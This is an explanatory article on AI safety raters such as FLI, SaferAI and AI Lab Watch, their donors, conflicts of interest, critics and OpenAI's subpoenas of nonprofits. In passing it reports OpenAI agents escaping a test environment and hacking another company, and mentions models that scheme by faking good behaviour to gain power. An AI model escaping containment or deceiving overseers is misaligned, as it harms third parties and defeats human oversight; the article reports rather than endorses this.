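# Who funds the organizations that rate AI developers' safety, what they campaign for, and whether it compromises them

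## The organizations that rate AI developers, and what independence means for them

AI safety ratings are grades that outside organizations (raters) give to the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They assess a developer's behavior, such as whether it tests models for dangerous abilities before release and who inside the company can stop a launch. Raters are mostly small nonprofits funded largely by a few wealthy donors who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. Some raters also campaign for regulation or for a halt to AI development. People disagree about whether raters can grade developers fairly given this funding and campaigning. Much of the disagreement is about how grades are produced and who controls each step.

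### The three main raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. FLI has graded AI developers since November 2024. The fourth and latest edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. FLI's staff and an outside review panel divide the work.

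The staff do everything up to the grading. They choose the companies, and for the current edition they used a public leaderboard of model quality to help. They also choose the indicators, which are individual items of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report safety flaws. This edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In April 2026 the staff sent every company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. They then compiled the answers, company documents and press reports into grading sheets, with a cut-off date of 3 June.

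The panel's seven members, most of them professors, then read the sheets for the domains closest to their expertise and give each company a letter grade per domain. FLI doesn't prescribe weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may base a grade on a single indicator while another weighs all of them. FLI converts the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade. The domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so an indicator's weight depends on which domain FLI has put it in. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain evenly, each of the four governance indicators would make up about 4% of the overall grade and each of the ten information-sharing indicators less than 2%.

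The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes the evidence its panel read but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. FLI says it chose the reviewers, who volunteered, for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. In July 2026, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points) and the French developer Mistral came last with an F (0.33). Mistral responded that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

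SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, has a narrower focus. It grades safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state how they will identify catastrophic risks from their models and what they will do about them. Siméon Campos founded the organization and sits on its board. He is also a technical expert at the standards bodies ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, according to his profile on the OECD's AI site, *Siméon Campos*. SaferAI first published ratings in October 2024 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, last updated them in July 2026.

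The main source on the method is a paper by SaferAI's own researchers, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under one criterion, for example, a framework should state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for chemical and biological risks. Scores range from 0%, if the framework does not mention the matter, to 100%, if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. One researcher first scored three dimensions,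 another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores look harsher than FLI's letter grades partly because the benchmark is deliberately out of reach. A company that matched the best existing commitment of every competitor would get only 51%. The scores also measure promises rather than practice, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, so a company can do well with a detailed document it ignores, or badly because its document leaves out much of its careful work. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind objected on similar grounds to the July 2025 edition, saying that SaferAI had not taken all of its safety efforts into account.

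AI Lab Watch was a one-man project that Zach Stein-Perlman launched in April 2024. He described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". He listed actions that companies could take against extreme risks, sorted them into categories, scored each company in percent and set the weights himself. In the final version, the seven companies' scores ranged from 0% to 70% on publishing and supporting safety research. None scored above 8% on preparing for models that scheme, which means faking good behaviour to gain power. On the site's home page, he calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

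Stein-Perlman had doubts about the rebuilt scorecard's numbers from the start. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he wrote that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many scores, he replied that they were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what 100%, or 37%, would mean and got no answer in the thread. According to a notice on the home page, he stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025, though he left open that he might return or hand it to someone else. In his online profile, he now describes his work as research for longtermist philanthropy, meaning for donors who give great weight to the far future.

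### Other trackers, and how far the ratings agree

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs the Seoul Tracker, which follows whether companies have kept the safety commitments they made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that have published a safety framework but doesn't grade them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that grades models rather than companies.

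The raters also borrow from one another. FLI took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, which gave it the underlying evidence as well, though FLI's panel does the scoring. For its existential safety domain FLI draws on AI Lab Watch's tally of published research. Agreement between two raters is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked separately. Five developers appear both in FLI's latest index and in SaferAI's 2025 paper:

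| Developer | FLI, overall grade (July 2026) | FLI, safety frameworks only (July 2026) | SaferAI, overall score (2025 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

The raters rank the companies in nearly the same order, except for Meta. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI's panel, working from SaferAI's indicators, put it behind. AI Lab Watch had a much wider gap, scoring Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, of which Meta's framework had more, while other raters also count research output and technical documentation. Some companies also revised their frameworks between the two assessments. Raters who share much the same outlook can disagree in this way, so a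 single surprising grade is poor evidence about anyone's motives.

### The donors behind the raters

Three names often come up in discussions of who backs the raters. The first is effective altruism (EA), a movement whose followers try to direct money and careers to whatever they estimate will do the most good. Many of its donors prioritize AI risk because they think even a modest chance of a global catastrophe outweighs most other problems. EA has no membership list, and the label "EA-linked" can refer to anything from a large grant to a few years of attending the same conferences.

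The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a much larger grantmaker that supports work on global health and science as well as AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both grantmakers have close historical ties to effective altruism and support organizations that work on AI risk.

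### Three kinds of independence

A rater is independent to the extent that it neither gains nor loses by the verdict it reaches. The gain or loss may come from the company under review, the donor who funds the rater, or the cause the rater wants to advance. A rater can be independent of one of these but not another, as three invented cases show.

Suppose a rater earns a third of its income by advising developers on their safety policies. One of these clients deserves a low grade, and its contract is up for renewal in the month the grades are published. The rater is not independent of that client, because it may lose the contract if it grades honestly.

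A rater that accepts no money from companies can still lack independence from a donor. Suppose one donor funds most of the rater's payroll and has told interviewers that a certain developer is the only responsible one in the industry. If the staff find that developer's latest testing poor and know that the donor has not yet decided on next year's grant, they may soften the grade even if the donor says nothing to them.

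In the last case, a rater has an endowment and doesn't depend on funders. It also campaigns for a law that would require developers to obtain a licence. Its draft index shows that most developers improved a good deal over the past year without any such law. Publishing that result would give the bill's opponents an argument. The people who must decide whether to publish have spent two years promoting the bill, so their difficulty is staying independent of their own cause.

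Independence from a cause is probably the hardest of the three to achieve in this field, since few people grade AI companies unless they think the risks are serious. The raters are open about this. The Future of Life Institute says in its two-page summary of the index that one aim is to create reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. SaferAI's stated objective, reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, is to make frontier AI safer and the companies more accountable. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch had no company or donor to please at its launch, but he wrote on his home page that he worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe.

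However, wanting safer AI in general does not commit a rater to a particular grade. A rater that hopes to influence companies through public pressure has a reason to keep grades low, but it also has a reason to reward improvement, because a company that gains nothing from improving may stop trying. As the licensing example suggests, a rater committed to one specific policy is under more pressure to reach particular findings, because some help that policy and others hurt it.

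### Conflict of interest and bias

A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a judgment, while bias means the judgment was actually swayed. A grant list or an employment history can be enough to establish a conflict. Establishing bias requires knowing what grade someone without the tie would have given on the same evidence, and usually no such grade exists. Courts face the same problem, so a judge whose brother is a party to a lawsuit must step aside even if she would have ruled correctly, because nobody could easily tell afterwards whether she had.

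SaferAI had a conflict of interest in rating G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Stelling and colleagues disclose in the footnotes of SaferAI's paper that SaferAI helped write the G42 safety framework they then graded. G42 came third of the twelve companies with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Favouritism would explain the score, but an honest scorer would also mark the framework highly if it contained what SaferAI's criteria reward, as a framework written with SaferAI's help will tend to.

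SaferAI publishes its reasoning, so a sceptic can check each of G42's scores for leniency. That check would not settle whether the 24% reflects how G42 manages risk or the advice it received in drafting the document. FLI does not grade G42, so its index cannot be used for comparison.

Donors can shape raters' opinions, but they can also fund raters who already agree with them. A donor who fears advanced AI will look for raters who share that fear, and those raters might have graded just as harshly without a large grant. Even then, the donor has affected which raters can afford to publish.

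## The charge that the raters serve their donors' cause

Some critics think donors do more than decide which raters can afford to publish. In their view, a few rich people who fear advanced AI are paying for a campaign, and the ratings are part of its material. Hardly anyone has made this argument in full against the raters themselves, since most critics attack EA as a whole. Put together from what they have said, it runs:

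1. A small circle of donors who believe AI could cause a catastrophe supplies much of the money for work on AI risk.
2. These donors pay for research, lobbying, journalism and ratings of AI companies alike.
3. They choose recipients who share their belief.
4. People who hold that belief will find almost any developer's precautions inadequate.
5. Therefore such a rater would give a bad grade whether or not the company was careless, and the grade is no evidence of carelessness.

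This argument requires only that donors fund worried people and that those people grade honestly. Because nobody has to lie or take orders, it is harder to answer than a charge of corruption.

The first two premises are factual, and grant lists and tax filings can largely settle them. The third is partly factual, because some grantmakers publish their criteria, but donors seldom put all their reasons in writing. The fourth is a judgment about how people behave, and the conclusion depends on it most.

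### Who has made the case

In 2023 Politico published the investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. As quoted in Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given the think tank RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for work on biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit, and Politico called him a luminary of the effective altruism community.

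Two years later, in September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who accused Matheny of "inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview" into government and its contractors. The article also quoted a 2017 speech in which Matheny encouraged effective altruists to take government jobs, even fairly junior ones. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and that RAND does not approach AI through the lens of existential threat.

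The complaint about journalism is closer to the one about ratings. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, attacks Tarbell, an organization that pays journalists to report on AI. Dossier argues that a funder who chooses which reporters to pay doesn't need to edit what they write. By the same reasoning, a donor who chooses the rater doesn't need to change the grades. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner ran a report headlined "Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue".

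The best-known version comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 he wrote on X that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires has spent $1 billion persuading them to. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for a poll gap in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The comparison is weak evidence for his claim, since the two countries differ in many ways besides EA donors' spending. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

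Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traces much of their money to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud. By her count, they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and Open Philanthropy is by far the largest source. She calls the result a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

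Roytburg's map supports the premise that a few donors supply much of the money, but it is weaker evidence that those donors direct a campaign. The total includes funding for research as well as advocacy, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The groups on the map use similar language but may not be coordinating. Open Philanthropy told her that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and to realize its "huge potential upsides".

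Industry also funds some of the criticism. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on election advertising. It opposes much of the regulation that safety groups want and says a "vast force" is working to slow AI down. It had raised more than $100 million by the time The Decoder published *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

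In September 2026 the Trump administration took up the argument. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. By mid-September, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior administration voices had made effective altruism a target. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists "as the enemy".

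Official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". According to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, a memo that circulated in the White House called effective altruism catastrophist, globalist and cult-like, and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, likened preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism. The memo also accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that Trump's allies are trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the first effective altruists, answered in an article published in Spanish as *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra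 el altruismo eficaz* that critics had misunderstood a movement meant to save lives and prevent catastrophes.

These attacks targeted a movement and a company, and they contain little that a reader could check against a particular grade. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) is more detailed. It describes a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown and follows the money and careers behind *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organize. It ties Guidelight's leaders to EA through details such as an old EA forum account, a 2016 conference talk and a political donation, and Encode through two disclosed supporters, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

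Funding ties of that kind are worth knowing about, but a forum account is poor evidence of a plan. The article also wrongly names Tallinn as FLI's leader. About 1,300 employees of the leading AI developers signed the letter, which means many of the people calling for a slowdown were paid by the industry rather than by EA donors.

Some critics of EA funding have no sympathy for Sacks or the administration. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026), written from the left, describes a movement that grew from a few quirky thinkers into a coalition with "substantial financial, media, and lobbying capacity". The article's main complaint is that EA gives the very rich a moral excuse for amassing wealth and power.

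### Objections to FLI's index

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered FLI's new index and noted that FLI "has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk". It added that FLI's review panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns, and named Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Russell warned a UN conference in Geneva about AI that same week. FLI's own press release mixed grading with advocacy, quoting Tegmark as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

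Axios's caveat supports the premise that the graders share a belief, but not the conclusion. Axios reported the findings as news and did not say that the panel had graded anyone unfairly.

Mistral, which came last, did object to the method, telling Axios that it penalizes open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a business that uses one can modify it and add its own safety controls. The company also said that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that independently scrutinized open models are a check on it.

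The domain grades published by the Future of Life Institute allow a rough test. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all Chinese developers, are also known for releasing open weights:

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F |
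| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score (out of 4.3) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

These four companies fill four of the bottom five places, as we would expect if Mistral's complaint were right. But Z.ai and Alibaba scored more than twice as high as Mistral, and on current harms they also beat Meta and xAI. Openness cannot explain why Mistral trails other open developers. Openness should also help with information sharing, where Mistral got a D-, though not answering FLI's survey may have lowered that grade. Mistral's openness is also limited. In December 2025 the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, called the Mistral 3 family "Lightweight on Openness".

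Mistral has a better point about what counts as safety. A panel that saw concentrated control of AI as a leading danger might give credit for releasing weights, while a panel worried about misuse or loss of control might see the same release as a hazard. The two panels could grade Mistral differently even if the evidence were complete and accurate. But FLI's president, Tegmark, said he was "very disappointed" that a European company came last, because Europe had been a leader in AI safety, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

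### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to ask some of its critics who funded them. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. OpenAI suspected that Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was backing nonprofits that opposed the change, and it sent those nonprofits subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents. By mid-October at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received one, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

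FLI, Encode and The Midas Project all received subpoenas. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that Tegmark received one personally in August and FLI received its own on 2 October. The Midas Project and its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, each got one on 19 August. Encode, a policy nonprofit with three staff, had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. A sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. The other recipients were Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the San Francisco Foundation, which shares the initials SFF with the Survival and Flourishing Fund but is a different organization.

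OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests sent to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces them. In one, OpenAI asked about gifts, loans or investments from Musk and entities affiliated with him. In another, it asked for documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, including every contributor's name and the amount and date of every contribution. Two requests concerned coordination or communication with FLI, which OpenAI listed alongside Musk, Meta and Zuckerberg. OpenAI also wanted all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53. In its subpoena to The Midas Project, OpenAI likewise asked for all of the group's funding sources, as well as its documents on OpenAI's governance and structure.

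Most recipients who answered in public denied any link to Musk. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Encode's lawyers objected to handing over private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Johnston told Field that The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so if Musk were funding it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, called the subpoenas "quite broad" and said the institute remained focused on its mission, but he did not discuss funding in his statement to Field.

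Kwon defended the requests as a routine step in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said this raised fair questions about an organization "whose funding has not been fully disclosed". He described The Midas Project as one of several groups that had campaigned against the restructuring, some of them "suddenly newly formed". Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* (2025). Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

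The inquiry settled little. In August 2025 the judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering because OpenAI was seeking so much. In October Kwon wrote, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that", and said most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that OpenAI later defeated Musk at trial. Published accounts of the subpoenas describe no document showing that Musk paid the groups.

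OpenAI wanted to know whether a commercial rival was paying its critics, while Sacks blames donors with a worldview. Encode's disclosed supporters fit Sacks's account better than they fit OpenAI's, and denying that Musk is involved does not rebut Sacks's charge.

The episode also shows that a company can make criticism risky. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project afterwards, in at least one case because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A small rater might grade a company more leniently for fear of such treatment, or more harshly out of anger. FLI's grades for OpenAI show no clear sign of either. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a C+ in the Winter 2025 index, which followed the subpoenas, and OpenAI slipped to a C in July 2026.

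### Motives and accuracy

Many of the people making the charge have something to gain from it. Mistral and OpenAI were objecting to organizations that judge them. Sacks comes from venture capital. His firm, Craft Ventures, did not immediately answer Roytburg's request for comment. Leading the Future's backers include the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. In May 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had all spoken with Trump shortly before he postponed an order on AI. Two months later, FLI gave Zuckerberg's company a D+ and Musk's an F.

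The critics are sometimes right, however, about hidden money on the safety side. Transformer found that Public First Action, which is not a rater but campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs. Leading the Future names all its donors, though it also funds a group that does not.

Most of the critics have interests too, so dismissing claims on that ground would rule out theirs along with the raters'. Adelstein made a similar point when he told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". It is more useful to ask how much a motive should lower a reader's confidence in a grade, and invented numbers can help answer that.

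Suppose 100 developers are careless and 100 are careful. A neutral rater gives low grades to 90 of the careless ones and 10 of the careful ones, so a developer with a low grade is 90% likely to be careless, up from 50% before the rating. A rater with a cause gives low grades to 95 of the careless developers and 60 of the careful ones, so a developer with a low grade is only about 61% likely to be careless (95 out of 155). A high grade from this rater is still strong evidence, since 40 of the 45 developers that receive one (89%) are careful. The critics' conclusion that readers learn nothing from a low grade would hold only if the rater gave low grades to careful and careless developers equally often.

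FLI's panel does distinguish between companies, but less in some domains than in others. Its grades for information sharing range from B+ to D-. In existential safety, the domain closest to the donors' central fear, no company got more than a D+ and six of the nine got an F. If the critics are right, grades there should be harsh and close together. But the same grades would also appear if no company knew how to control a system much more capable than today's, which is roughly the reviewers' explanation, so the grades alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

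Raters' own beliefs also seem to affect these grades more than money does. AI Lab Watch, which launched without funding, graded developers' preparation for scheming models about as harshly as FLI's panel grades their work on existential safety. This is evidence against the idea that donors pay for low grades, but donors could still be choosing to fund people who would give low grades anyway.

A rater's motives matter least when outsiders can check its findings. FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Anyone can test that finding by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. It is much harder to check how many points the companies should lose for the change, because that depends on how serious each reviewer thinks the danger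 is.

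## The charge that the raters' donors are too close to the companies

David Sacks thinks EA donors are paying to turn the public against AI companies. Other critics suspect that raters who depend on these donors will go easy on one company, Anthropic, because they see many of the donors as friends or relatives of people at Anthropic, or as shareholders in it. Both complaints could be right, since a rater could give the whole industry low scores and still rank Anthropic first.

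### Who thinks the ties are too close

Some of the accusations come from campaigners who want AI development to stop. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly said that Coefficient Giving withholds money from her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A grantmaker can turn down a protest group for other reasons, such as doubting that protest works, so the refusal alone doesn't show that Elmore is right about the motive.

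Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of EA, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. One user of the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suited their interests. The user also warned that outsiders could portray the recipients as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

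People inside the AI safety community who share this worry seldom claim that donors give orders. An Anthropic employee sees a nonprofit that tests models under the company's own safety policy as useful, and one that wants the company to shut down as mistaken. If enough employees give to what they sincerely believe in, the testing groups will have money to hire while groups that want a shutdown struggle to raise it. Some in the community compare this with a drug company that funds the institute testing its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute will find it harder to announce that a drug doesn't work.

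The social ties are easy to document. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported in February that he had joined Anthropic and was working on its responsible scaling policy, the company's safety framework and one of the documents that raters grade. He then led the development of the version that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco that month, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Dario and Daniela Amodei, however, have distanced themselves from EA.

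These ties connect Anthropic to a grantmaker and a movement, but not to the people who assign grades. A rater's staff might still hesitate to offend a grantmaker whose co-founder wrote the policy under review, and friendship can cause that hesitation even when no money is involved.

### What the donors own

In May 2021 Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Tallinn had invested in DeepMind before it became part of Google and was an early backer of OpenAI. He also co-founded FLI and has sat on its board from the start, so he has helped govern a rater while investing in a company it grades.

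Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks that prominent founders can easily raise money without him, so declining to invest would barely slow them down, and that earning more lets him give more. He accepts that the criticism is fair and has said that he hesitated before investing in Anthropic because it risked signalling approval. Public records don't make clear how much of his stake he still holds. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn has said that this limits his giving.

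He has combined the two roles elsewhere. In 2018 and 2020 he gave Faculty, a London AI company, cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for safety research. According to Kahn, Tallinn's investment firm held just under 9% of Faculty's shares. The gifts paid for work on making AI systems fairer and easier to understand, and also helped a company he partly owned.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, by contrast, moved a $500 million Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle that reinvests the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). They also gave $1 million to FLI and, in 2017, $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

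Putting the shares in a nonprofit vehicle removes most of the couple's personal financial reason to want a higher price. But philanthropists usually want bigger budgets too, and the couple's budget for giving grows with Anthropic's value. That value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, when the company raised another $65 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Shares held throughout would have more than doubled in value in about three months.

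### Musk as donor and competitor

Shortly after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014, Elon Musk provided seed funding for its program of academic grants in AI safety, according to FLI's *Finances* page. He was also an early backer of OpenAI, and he founded xAI in 2023. FLI now grades both companies.

This history gives people reason to suspect that a rater favours xAI out of gratitude to its founder, Musk, or that it treats OpenAI harshly because Musk has fought the company in court. OpenAI's subpoenas reflected the second suspicion.

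FLI now refuses donations from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as examples. It also says that Tallinn, who votes as one of five directors under a conflict-of-interest policy, is the only donor with any influence on its positions. We have only FLI's word for this, since its audited accounts can show who gave money but not who had influence. The accounts do make it unlikely that FLI depends on Musk today. Its largest gift by far came from Vitalik Buterin in 2021, and part of it serves as an endowment.

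### Anthropic's founders and staff as donors

Critics worry most about money that has largely yet to arrive. Anthropic's seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Using a Forbes estimate that each owned about 1.8% of the company, Transformer put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. At May's valuation, the pledge on those same shares would be worth roughly $90 billion, after allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold.

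Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February and had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing by June. Nobody can force the founders to keep their pledges. In January Fortune (2026) reported that critics complained that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires, had not yet followed through.

Karnofsky himself has pointed out the problem this wealth creates. Anthropic's February policy recommends that major developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky then wrote on the forum LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic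 shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

Nonprofits have prepared for this unevenly. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has also turned down gifts to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees. Transformer has its own conflict of interest, which it discloses, because Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

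None of those organizations is a rater, and Transformer named no rater that had accepted or refused a gift from Anthropic's founders or staff. The rule on FLI's finances page applies to companies, so its wording does not cover an Anthropic engineer who gives her own money, although FLI might refuse that too. A rule limited to companies made more sense when few of their employees could afford to support a nonprofit.

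Much of the money may pass through intermediaries such as Coefficient Giving, which now invites other wealthy donors into its funds. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) described the organization as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said he had basically no idea how much would come, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make up their own minds.

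An intermediary can shield a rater from a donor's wishes if the donor gives up control over the grants. It can also concentrate influence, because hundreds of donors who would have chosen different charities instead follow one organization's judgment. Coefficient acknowledged part of this problem in October 2025, when it published a post urging other funders of AI safety to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

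Donors' ties to AI companies have already created a possible conflict of interest in a related field, the investigation of AI incidents. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two organizations that later investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Coefficient's main donors hold a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and a damaging report on OpenAI could have raised the value of that stake. OpenAI brought Redwood in anyway, either because it considered the connection too remote to matter or because it had few qualified investigators to choose from.

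Future money of this kind depends on the AI companies' stock-market listings, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. A nonprofit that plans next year's budget around gifts of Anthropic shares therefore has a financial interest in the listing going well, even if no donor ever contacts it about its work.

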